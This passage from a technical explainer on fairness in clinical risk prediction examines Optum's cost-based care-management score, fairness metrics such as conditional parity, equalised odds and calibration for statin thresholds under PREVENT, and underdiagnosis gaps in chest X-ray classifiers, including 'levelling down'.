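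New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019 about its product Impact Pro. They called its results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Government Technology reports that they told the company to either show that the product did not perpetuate "racially disparate impacts" or stop using it. The regulators were using "disparate impact" in its broad legal sense. Impact Pro's disparate impact ratio would not have indicated a disadvantage to Black patients.

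Another vendor, Milliman (2020), began to test its own cost models for racial bias the following year.

### Cost labels in 2025 and 2026

Care programmes still rank patients by cost or use of services. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, report that Medicaid programmes typically choose 3 to 5 per cent of enrollees, usually with scores that predict future cost or hospital and emergency visits. Black patients in the Science study had lower total costs for a given level of illness but higher emergency costs, so predicting emergency visits instead of total cost may reduce or even reverse the bias.

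Sheth and colleagues question the assumption behind all of these scores that the patients at highest risk will benefit most. They studied 9,266 high-risk Medicaid patients in Washington State. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by predicted risk of acute care, while another switched to ranking them by how much the programme was expected to reduce that risk. Only about a fifth of the patients at the top of one list were also at the top of the other. After the switch, acute care visits were lower by 92 per 1,000 member-months, about half the expected rate.

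An effect that large needs confirmation. The clinics were not assigned at random, and all but one of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme. Only 31 per cent of the patients engaged with it. The estimated effect among those patients would account for about 64 of the 92 avoided visits, so the other 28 or so would have to come from patients who received no help. The estimated reduction was 65 visits for Black patients and 106 for White patients. The intervals overlap, but a substantial racial difference in benefit remains possible.

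Better predictions of cost do not solve the problem. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026) describes a model called Franklin, intended to set payments to health plans. It explains far more of the variation in cost among Black beneficiaries than Medicare's existing formula does. It also places 15.8 per cent of them in the lowest tenth of predicted cost, close to the 16.0 per cent who were in the lowest tenth of actual cost. The existing formula places 10.1 per cent there. But if a hospital used such a model to find patients in need, the model's greater accuracy would make the hospital more likely to overlook people who cost little because they get little care.

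Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* outlines two payment algorithms that set "fair spending targets" for racial and ethnic groups instead of reproducing past spending. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (2025) reports that such changes could reduce disparities without disrupting the payment system. Higher payments for a group don't guarantee that health plans will spend the money on patients in that group.

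*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect a bad label before anyone trains the final model. The measure estimates how much data a model needs to learn the patterns in each group, and a large difference between groups suggests that the label selects different kinds of patients. In a test on 1,024 patients from the released claims data, the measure differed clearly between high-risk Black and White patients when the label was total cost (0.47 on a logarithmic scale, 95 per cent interval 0.36 to 0.52). When the label was chronic conditions, the interval included zero.

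The method needs little data, but the researchers tested it here on a case whose answer they already knew. A label that missed the same illnesses in both groups could also pass, because similarity between groups does not show that the label measures need accurately.

Reviewers generally favour changing the label. In *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, Sasseville, Ouellet and colleagues (2025) examined 17 attempts to reduce bias and rated relabelling among the most promising methods. But their main example of relabelling is the *Science* study itself, so the review adds little independent evidence.

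### Comparing patients who are equally ill

The prediction ratio failed in this case because it compared all Black patients with all White patients, although one group was much sicker. Conditional demographic parity compares only patients at the same level of illness. If L is the level of illness, it requires:

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = B), for every level l

Matos and colleagues consider this metric especially relevant when legitimate factors, such as other illnesses, justify different risk estimates. They add that it fits EU non-discrimination law. An invented example with 1,000 patients in each group shows what it can reveal:

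| Active conditions | White patients | White patients selected | Black patients | Black patients selected | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 800 | 0 | 600 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 or 3 | 150 | 6 (4%) | 250 | 5 (2%) | 0.50 |
| 4 or more | 50 | 20 (40%) | 150 | 36 (24%) | 0.60 |
| All | 1,000 | 26 (2.6%) | 1,000 | 41 (4.1%) | 1.58 |

The overall ratio is close to the hospital's, but a Black patient with four or more conditions is much less likely to be selected than an equally ill White patient. If the programme kept its 67 places and the same relative priority for sicker patients, but selected Black and White patients at equal rates at each level of illness, about 49 places would go to Black patients and 18 to White patients, and the overall ratio would be 2.7.

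This check is the reverse of the one in the Science study, which compared illness among patients with equal scores. The two checks can give different results when illness is more common in one group, for the same reason that calibration and equalised odds can conflict. But if a score ranks patients by cost, and Black patients cost less at every level of illness, both checks will usually show the problem.

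The result of a conditional parity test depends on which legitimate factor is chosen as L. If L is the outcome that the model predicts, conditional parity is the same as equalised odds. An auditor who chose past spending as L, and so compared patients with equal spending, would probably find little wrong with the hospital's score, because the adjustment would remove the disparity under investigation.

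Counting recorded illnesses is better, but missing diagnoses can still hide the harm. Suppose 60 of the 150 sickest Black patients in the example have too few recorded diagnoses to reach the top level, and the programme selects none of them. The records would then show 36 of 90 selected, or 40 per cent, the same rate as for White patients.

If levels are broad, equal selection rates can still leave Black patients with too few places, as would happen if Black patients in the top level typically had six conditions and White patients had four. Narrower levels reduce this problem but leave fewer patients in each. At the hospital, the score selected Black patients only about 530 times in three years, and splitting those cases by number of conditions, severity and age would soon leave groups too small to compare.

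A measure of what patients can do may sometimes be a better choice for L than a list of their diagnoses. *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* (2026) examines the algorithms that states use to identify medically frail adults. The existing algorithms missed most adults with functional disabilities, and missed a larger share of those who were Black, rural, or American Indian and Alaska Native. A redesign with broader diagnostic criteria and more data sources identified more disabled people in every group and narrowed the racial gaps, without setting a target for any group's selection rate.

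## Cardiovascular risk scores: equal error rates against equal treatment at equal risk

Conditional demographic parity requires equal treatment for patients who are equally ill. Doctors follow a similar rule when they prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, to people who have never had a heart attack or stroke. They estimate the person's risk of having one in the next ten years and usually offer the drug if the estimate reaches a threshold, which is the same for everyone. If the estimates are right, people at equal risk get the same offer. But when heart disease is more common in one group than another, the two groups will usually have different flag rates and error rates, so the rule will look unfair in an audit based on parity metrics.

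### From a risk estimate to a prescription

Until 2026, US doctors estimated the risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, which had separate formulas for each sex and for Black and white patients, and recommended statins from 7.5 per cent. The 2026 guideline replaced them with a set of equations called PREVENT. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarise the new thresholds for people without known cardiovascular disease:

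| Ten-year risk | Category | Advice on statins |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | Low | Reasonable at ages 30 to 59 if LDL cholesterol is 160 to 189 mg/dL or 30-year risk is at least 10% |
| 3% to below 5% | Borderline | Reasonable after a discussion between doctor and patient |
| 5% to below 10% | Intermediate | Recommended, at moderate intensity or higher |
| 10% or more | High | Recommended, at high intensity |

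PREVENT uses age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes, smoking, body mass index and kidney function, but not race. PREVENT's estimates are about 40 to 50 per cent lower than the old ones, according to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026). An old estimate of 7.5 per cent becomes roughly 4 per cent, so the new threshold of 5 per cent is slightly stricter.

*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) applied both guidelines to a national survey of 24,199 adults. At the thresholds for a firm recommendation, the number of Americans who take statins or should be offered them fell by 3.0 million. The weaker "reasonable" recommendations raised the number by 20.8 million, mainly because of the 30-year rule. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia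 Guideline* (2026) reports a separate analysis of the same survey programme, which estimated that eligibility rose by nearly 25 million.

The firm recommendations fell by 4.3 percentage points among Black adults and 1.5 points among White adults. A parity metric would show this difference, but not whether the old or the new equations were wrong. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* reports that the old equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group of a large community cohort, and that PREVENT was much more accurate. Some of the people who lost a recommendation had therefore probably never reached the level of risk meant to trigger one. Diao and colleagues are still concerned because Black adults die of cardiovascular disease more often than White adults and are already less likely to get a statin at the same level of risk.

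### Two levels of risk

To separate the effect of the threshold from any fault in the equations, suppose the risk estimates are exactly right. Every patient has a ten-year risk of either 2 or 20 per cent, and doctors treat everyone above 7.5 per cent. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are at 20 per cent. An "event" is a heart attack or stroke that would happen within ten years without treatment.

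| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 20% risk, all treated | 500 | 200 |
| Patients at 2% risk, none treated | 500 | 800 |
| Events among treated patients | 100 | 40 |
| Events among untreated patients | 10 | 16 |
| True positive rate | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| False positive rate | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The example badly violates demographic parity, with a prediction ratio of 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40, and it also violates equal opportunity and equalised odds. Yet in both groups, patients with a 20 per cent risk get a statin and patients with a 2 per cent risk do not. The new threshold of 5 per cent would give the same results, because nobody in the example has a risk between 5 and 7.5 per cent.

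The positive predictive values match only because all the treated patients have the same risk. If some of the treated patients in group B had a risk of 10 per cent instead of 20, these values would differ between the groups too.

The prediction ratio is lower than the label ratio, which is 56 / 110 = 0.51, even though the risk estimates are perfect. This is because the threshold turns a difference in the mix of risks into a larger difference in treatment. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the model exaggerates the difference in illness, since a model with equal error rates would have a prediction ratio between 0.51 and 1.

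The true positive rates differ because low-risk patients account for 16 of the 56 events in group B and 10 of the 110 in group A. Doctors couldn't have found those 16 patients in advance, since nothing in the data distinguishes them from the other 784 people with a 2 per cent risk.

### What equalising would cost

To equalise the rates, doctors would have to treat some patients at 2 per cent or refuse some at 20 per cent. Net benefit measures the cost. It weights false positives by the odds at the threshold t, which are t / (1 − t), so at 7.5 per cent each false positive counts as about 0.081 of a true positive. Treating one patient whose true risk is s therefore adds, on average:

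s − (1 − s) × t / (1 − t) = (s − t) / (1 − t)

This is positive above the threshold and negative below it. Treating a patient at 20 per cent risk adds 0.135 of a true positive, and treating one at 2 per cent risk subtracts 0.059. No other choice of patients gives a higher total than the single threshold, because it already includes every patient whose treatment adds to the total and none whose treatment subtracts from it.

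Per 1,000 patients, group A's net benefit is 100 − 400 × 0.081, or about 68 true positives, and group B's is 40 − 160 × 0.081, or about 27. The next table shows the effect of doctors departing from the threshold to satisfy a parity metric.

| Policy | Departure from the threshold | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Net benefit, A | Net benefit, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
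| Single threshold | None | 0.91 and 0.71 | 0.45 and 0.17 | 68 | 27 |
| Equal opportunity, treating more of B | Treat 545 at 2% in B | 0.91 and 0.91 | 0.45 and 0.74 | 68 | −5 |
| Equal opportunity, treating fewer of A | Refuse 107 at 20% in A | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.35 and 0.17 | 53 | 27 |
| Equalised odds | Refuse 65 at 20% in A and treat 213 at 2% in B | 0.79 and 0.79 | 0.39 and 0.39 | 59 | 14 |
| Demographic parity | Treat 300 at 2% in B | 0.91 and 0.82 | 0.45 and 0.48 | 68 | 9 |

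None of these policies benefits either group. Treating enough low-risk patients in group B to match A's true positive rate leaves B worse off than if nobody in B took a statin. The equalised odds policy shown has the smallest total loss of any such policy, but it still harms both groups. Doctors would also have to choose the 65 and the 213 patients by lottery, since they couldn't tell apart patients at the same level of risk.

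The gap between 68 and 27 is not necessarily unfair. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting net benefit for each group, but not aiming to make it equal. If a group with worse health gains more from a model, the difference in health between the groups narrows.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, estimate that a moderate-intensity statin cuts ten-year risk by 27.5 per cent. At that rate, events in the example would fall from 110 to about 83 in group A and from 56 to 45 in group B with the single threshold. The gap between the groups would shrink from 54 to about 38, compared with about 42 under the equalised odds policy.

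### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict arises more generally. Their paper followed a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Critics had shown that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

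The theorem covers three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated within each group.
2. People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
3. People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it, and suppose both are the same in every group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p, so:

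p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

Rearranging gives x = p × (1 − y + x). If this holds for two different values of p, both x and 1 − y + x must be zero, so x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. In the two-risk example, the average predicted risk among patients who have an event is 18.4 per cent in group A and 14.9 per cent in group B. Among the other patients, it is 10.1 per cent in group A and 5.1 per cent in group B.

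Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but do not guarantee equal error rates. Suppose everyone in a third group has a risk of 11 per cent. This group has the same base rate as A, but doctors would treat everyone in it, so its true and false positive rates would both be 1.

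The theorem concerns average scores, so a calibrated score can still have equal error rates at a particular threshold. Suppose the equal-errors model from the first section gives flagged patients a risk of 67 per cent in group A and 47 per cent in group B, and unflagged patients a risk of 5 per cent in A and 2 per cent in B. These scores are calibrated, and a threshold of 10 per cent gives both groups the same error rates. But at a threshold of 50 per cent, nobody in B would be flagged.

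*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives the corresponding result for yes-or-no predictions. If base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, a model cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive values for positive and negative results.

### Training models for equal error rates

These results show that some loss is unavoidable, but not how large it is in real data. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) measured the loss for 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic. The study used records from Stanford's hospitals, a US insurance claims database and the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. The outcomes included death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days, and the study grouped patients by race and ethnicity, sex or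 age.

They trained neural networks to minimise the usual prediction error plus a penalty, λ × R, where R grows as a model departs from parity and λ sets the weight on R. They tried ten values of λ from 0.001 to 10, with separate versions of R for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds.

Without a penalty for unequal error rates, the models had low calibration error in every group, although they ranked patients better in some groups than in others. With few exceptions, stronger penalties reduced performance in every group, and they usually worsened calibration too. In one case, Stanford's readmission model, the strongest equal opportunity penalty slightly widened the gap between the sexes that it was meant to narrow.

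Penalties for departing from demographic parity had more varied effects. Some barely changed performance, and one raised the AUC for Black patients in the Stanford readmission model from 0.66 to 0.69. This increase is weak evidence because it is based on only about 45 readmissions. Stanford's data included 7,813 Black patients, and the test set contained a tenth of all patients. Pfohl and colleagues also caution that a different method of imposing parity might have reduced accuracy less.

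In the 2022 study, Pfohl and colleagues directly examined the decision to start statins, using insurance claims for people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. They trained models to predict a heart attack, stroke or death from coronary disease within ten years. They then calculated net benefit at risk thresholds of 7.5 and 20 per cent, the limits of the intermediate-risk category at the time.

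The model without a fairness penalty showed the same pattern as the two-risk example. Black patients, who had the highest incidence, had the highest true and false positive rates, and Asian patients had the lowest. A penalty for departing from equalised odds narrowed these gaps, but the AUC fell in every group as the penalty grew.

A small penalty improved calibration, because the original model had slightly overestimated risk, and had little effect on net benefit. A large penalty substantially reduced net benefit in every group. It moved the estimates towards the average, making them too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk patients.

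Pfohl and colleagues then corrected the thresholds for this miscalibration. For example, if 7.5 per cent of patients with an estimate of 10 per cent had an event, they would treat patients with estimates of 10 per cent or more. This correction recovered most of the lost net benefit, but the error rates again differed by about as much as in the original model, or more. Even then, no penalised model had a higher net benefit than the original model with its threshold also corrected.

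The researchers also tried training a separate model for each group, penalising differences in accuracy, and optimising for the group with the worst results. None of these methods consistently improved on ordinary training with everyone's data. The small gains in net benefit that did occur came from better calibration.

Stanford HAI's *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022) describes a related study by Foryciarz and others, which used data on more than 25,000 people. The study compared equalised odds with recalibrating the estimates separately for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. Recalibration matched the guideline better for people at low risk but widened some differences in error rates. Equalised odds would have led to more over-prescribing and more under-prescribing. But recalibration needs enough patients in each group, and dividing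 the data into four leaves fewer people for each correction, especially at high risk.

### Unequal performance in representative data

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model, with unlimited representative data, will usually perform differently across groups. An auditor who finds unequal error rates therefore can't conclude from them alone that the training data left out some patients. The researchers studied several ways in which groups can differ. In the table, an estimate has "the same meaning" if patients with equal estimates have equal risk in every group, and "yes" means that the best possible model guarantees the property.

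| How the groups differ | Same meaning, if the model ignores group | Equal error rates, if the model ignores group | Same meaning, if the model uses group | Equal error rates, if the model uses group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of characteristics, as in the two-risk example | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Risk for people with the same characteristics | No | No | Yes | No |
| How common the illness is, but not its symptoms | No | Yes | Yes | No |
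| Symptoms of the illness, but not how common it is | No | No | Yes | No |

Equal error rates are guaranteed only when an illness has the same symptoms in both groups and the model ignores group. If the illness is twice as common in group B, the model's estimates are then wrong, because two patients with the same symptoms get the same estimate even though the patient in B is more likely to be ill.

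To test whether such differences explain a gap in performance, Pfohl and colleagues weight the whole population to resemble one group and then compare the results. A simpler version for the two-risk example counts each high-risk patient in group A as 0.4 of a person and each low-risk patient as 1.6, which gives A the same mix of risks as B. A's true and false positive rates then match B's, at 0.71 and 0.17, so the mix of risks explains the entire gap.

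In US census data, differences in people's characteristics explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups when models predicted income than when they predicted enrolment in public health insurance. For public insurance, including race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. But the method can't distinguish an unavoidable gap from a bad fit, because even a very poor model that ignores group will pass the check in the first row of the table once the auditor adjusts for patients' characteristics.

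Selection bias can make a model that fits the data well give wrong risk estimates for the full population. If inclusion in the data depends only on group or only on patients' characteristics, a model that fits each group as well as possible stays correct in the full population. If inclusion depends only on the outcome, equal estimates still mean equal risk across groups, but the estimates are wrong. If it depends on both the outcome and group, the estimates may be wrong and equal estimates may not mean equal risk.

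Suppose a data set leaves out half of the people in group B who had no event, but nobody else. A model trained on these data would estimate a low-risk patient's risk at 2 per cent in group A and an identical patient's at 3.9 per cent in group B, which is borderline under the 2026 guideline. The model would still appear perfectly calibrated for both groups in that data set, so an auditor could find the error only with outside information about who was missing.

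### Ranking patients across groups

Auditors often calculate the AUC separately for each group, which compares patients only with others in their group. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can also miss a problem. If a model doubled every estimate for one group, that group's AUC would not change, although many more of its members would reach the threshold. The paper therefore proposes a group-level AUC, which uses every pair of patients that includes at least one member of the group.

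They tested PREVENT on the health records of 166,088 people, of whom 1.8 per cent had a heart attack or stroke. They calculated the AUC and the concordance index, a similar measure that accounts for when events happen. The concordance index is the probability that, of two people, the one who has an event sooner had the higher estimated risk.

| | Concordance, within group | Concordance, group level | AUC, within group | AUC, group level |
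|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

The group-level figures show differences that don't appear in the within-group figures, but the direction of those differences depends on whether concordance or AUC is used. PREVENT seems to rank Asian and Hispanic patients unusually well by concordance and unusually badly by AUC, and the reverse is true for patients with public insurance. The two measures should mostly match, as they do within groups, because events were so rare that nearly every pair in either measure consists of one person with an event and one without. Wang and colleagues describe the patterns as related but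 not identical, which doesn't explain the reversal. Without an explanation, we can't tell from these results which groups PREVENT ranks badly.

Rankings across groups can also differ when every estimate is right. In the two-risk example, counting ties as half, a patient from A who has an event outranks a patient from B who does not with probability 0.87. A patient from B who has an event outranks a patient from A who does not with probability 0.63. The probabilities differ because A has more high-risk patients. Checking calibration within each group would detect doubled estimates more directly, without raising this false alarm.

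### How a calibrated score can hide harm

Calibration is not enough either, because a calibrated score can fail to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. Suppose a model gives everyone in group B the group's average risk, 5.6 per cent. The score is calibrated, since 5.6 per cent of them will have an event. But at a threshold of 7.5 per cent, nobody in B gets a statin, including the 200 people whose true risk is 20 per cent, and the group's net benefit falls from 27 to zero. Lowering the threshold to 5 per cent would give everyone in B a statin, including the 800 people whose true risk is 2 per cent.

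Real models may do this less obviously, for example if they leave out a blood test that matters more in one group. Error rates are a useful warning here, because a true positive rate of zero in B and 0.91 in A would prompt a closer look, even though the model would still pass a calibration check. The best evidence of the problem would be a second model that uses more detailed data and has a higher net benefit in B.

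Averages for broad groups can hide errors in a similar way. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* compares predicted with observed cardiovascular disease, using a measure that equals 1 when the two match on average. It was 1.18 for Asian patients overall, but 1.06 for Filipino patients and 1.39 for Korean patients. For White patients it was 0.84, an error in the opposite direction. If these errors are similar at every level of risk, a White and an Asian patient with the same estimate have real risks that differ by a factor of about 1.4, so a shared threshold does not give equal treatment at equal risk.

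A biased outcome measure can also make a miscalibrated score look calibrated, as happened when a score used an insurer's costs as a proxy for illness. Suppose the records capture every heart attack and stroke in group A but only three-quarters of those in group B. A model calibrated to these records will underestimate risk in B by a quarter, so patients in B will need a true risk of 10 per cent to reach the 7.5 per cent threshold. Pfohl and colleagues assume in their 2022 study that no such difference in recording exists, and they recommend looking for a less biased outcome measure when one does.

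The case for a shared threshold also depends on patients at equal risk benefiting equally from treatment. If a statin cuts risk by 27.5 per cent, treating 100 people at 7.5 per cent risk prevents about two events, so a threshold of 7.5 per cent implies that the drug's harms and inconvenience to those 100 people are about as bad as two events. If the statin cut risk by only 20 per cent in group B, with the same harms, the right threshold for that group would be about 10.3 per cent. Equal benefit seems a reasonable assumption for women and men, since Diao and colleagues cite evidence that statins reduce major cardiovascular events by similar proportions in both. Individual patients may still weigh the harms differently, which is one reason the guideline recommends a discussion at borderline risk.

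Whether two people are at equal risk also depends on the period over which risk is measured. A 45-year-old with a ten-year risk of 2.5 per cent qualifies for a statin if their 30-year risk is at least 10 per cent. A 65-year-old with the same ten-year risk can't qualify this way, because the 30-year rule stops at age 59. The guideline treats them differently on the reasoning that the younger person has more years of exposure to high cholesterol ahead.

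## Chest X-ray classifiers: when parity is reached by making a group worse off

A chest X-ray classifier predicts whether a patient has a condition now, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs, whereas a statin model predicts events up to ten years ahead. A hospital with too few radiologists could use an X-ray classifier for triage, to decide whose images a doctor examines first. Developers usually train these classifiers on labels for about a dozen conditions and a "no finding" label for images that show none of them.

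In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a standard neural network on three public data sets, separately and combined. They gave the network only the images and used one decision threshold for all patients.

| Data set | Hospital | Images | Patients | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 371,858 | 65,079 | 0.834 |
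| CheXpert | Stanford | 223,648 | 64,740 | 0.805 |
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health (NIH), Bethesda | 112,120 | 30,805 | 0.835 |

They then compared the underdiagnosis rate, which is the share of images with a recorded condition that the model labels "no finding". This is a false positive rate because label 1 means healthy here, even though the mistake is a missed illness.

In triage, a false "no finding" is more harmful than a wrong diagnosis because it sends an ill patient to the back of the queue and may end the investigation. A patient with a wrong diagnosis still sees a clinician, who can correct it using symptoms and other tests.

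In the Boston data, the only dataset that included race and insurance, underdiagnosis rates were higher for female patients, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were for patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. Female and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford and combined data.

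The NIH data were an exception, with the highest rates for men and people over 80. The estimate for the over-80s is based on only 37 images, and the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses it is studying.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained later models on the Boston images and found that rates of missed illness differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

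### Where the gap comes from

The groups with more missed illness also had fewer false alarms. The models were therefore more likely to label members of these groups healthy, rather than simply being less accurate for them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models amplify a bias already present in medical care.

A single threshold can produce the same pattern when illness is less common in one group, as it did in the statin example, where the risk estimates were exact. Two results suggest this is part of the explanation. First, a "no finding" was more often correct for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones. Second, *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) found more missed illness among Black patients than White patients at a fixed threshold, but no significant difference in AUC or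 calibration error.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even if illness is rarer in one group, because ill people in that group would otherwise be more likely to go untreated. This does disadvantage those patients, but equalising the rates would give more of the group's healthy members false alarms, as in the statin example.

The labels are also a problem because software extracted them from radiologists' written reports. When Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist check 1,200 Boston reports labelled "no finding", only 64.1 per cent of the labels were correct. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. If a model repeats a wrong "no finding" label, an audit counts the missed illness as a correct answer. The audits therefore probably understate missed illness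 most among the oldest patients, and the true age gap could be smaller than the measured one.

### How a gap of zero can hide harm

Suppose a model detects 90 per cent of ill patients in group A and 80 per cent in group B, and each group has 1,000 ill patients. The next table shows five ways to change the model.

| Change | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B | Gap | Ill patients missed | Lowest sensitivity |
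|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 300 | 0.80 |
| B improves | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 200 | 0.90 |
| B improves and A worsens | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 300 | 0.85 |
| A worsens | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 400 | 0.80 |
| Both worsen | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 | 440 | 0.78 |
| Both improve, A by less | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 160 | 0.88 |

Four of the changed models have a sensitivity gap of zero, including one that misses 140 more ill patients than the original. The model that misses the fewest ill patients has a gap of 0.08, so an auditor ranking the models by gap would put it behind all four. The ratio of the two sensitivities has the same fault, since it is 1 whenever they are equal.

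Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call it "levelling down" when a method reaches equality by making a group worse off without helping anyone else. They give the example of a lung cancer model with lower sensitivity for Black patients. Its developers could first reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high-risk, which would find more cancers but also cause more false alarms. Once further false alarms became unacceptable, they could still narrow the gap by reclassifying some uncertain white patients as low-risk. This would miss more cancers in white patients without finding any more in Black patients.

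Developers can make a group worse off without intending to. A parity constraint requires two rates to match but doesn't specify at what value, and developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions. The most accurate way to reach parity therefore tends to raise the rate in one group and lower it in the other.

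Mittelstadt and colleagues observed this when they ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. In the credit example, reweighing produced parity by raising the rate for women and lowering it for men. They point out that fairness reports often give only the difference between groups, so readers can't tell who gained and who lost.

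### Training X-ray models for equal error rates

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary training with nine alternatives on the Boston and Stanford images. The models predicted "no finding", a collapsed lung or a fracture, and the researchers compared groups by race and ethnicity, sex and age. Four of the methods aimed at equalised odds, and three aimed to improve results for the patients or groups with the worst predictions. The other two were simpler. One trained a separate model for each group, and the other repeated images from smaller groups until all groups were the same size. (This balances groups, not outcomes, so it differs from the balancing that distorted risk estimates in the cancer example.)

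The researchers gradually increased the penalty for unequal error rates in three of the equalised odds methods. With no penalty, each method was the same as training on equal-sized groups. With a large enough penalty, the gaps in both error rates fell to zero, but no group benefited. Any rise in the share of positive cases a model found came with a matching rise in false positives. At the penalties that achieved equality, AUC was much lower and calibration was worse. Penalised training on hospital records had similar results.

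None of the three methods aimed at the worst predictions did better than training on equal-sized groups. This is discouraging for specialised fairness methods, although the result covers only methods available in 2022 and one type of neural network.

Yang and colleagues were more successful, at least within one hospital. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston images, covering four diagnoses, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. The rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Some methods closed this gap with a similar overall AUC.

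The two studies' results may differ because the studies used different targets. Zhang and colleagues required both error rates to match. Yang and colleagues measured only the gap in missed illness rates, which a model can close by shifting its scores for one group without ranking patients any worse. An unchanged AUC also doesn't show whether the worse-off group improved. For "no finding", models with smaller error-rate gaps tended to have larger calibration gaps.

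### Whether fairness survives a move to another hospital

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on images from other hospitals, including some in Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere. Fairness was much less predictable. For each of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient grouping, the researchers calculated the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere. In five, the correlation was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, it was positive but below 0.5. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, compared by age, to −0.50 for a collapsed lung, compared by sex and race together.

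One model trained at Stanford gave false "no finding" results at almost the same rate for women and men there. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left the women's rate 3.2 points higher than the men's.

Choosing models whose internal representation of an image revealed the least about the patient's age, sex or race led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Yang and colleagues suggest that models use such information as a shortcut, relying on correlations that may not hold at another hospital. They add that removing this information would be a mistake when a characteristic such as sex directly affects disease risk.

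These findings are not fully independent of the earlier ones. Haoran Zhang and Marzyeh Ghassemi worked on all three studies, which also used the same kind of network and some of the same images.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

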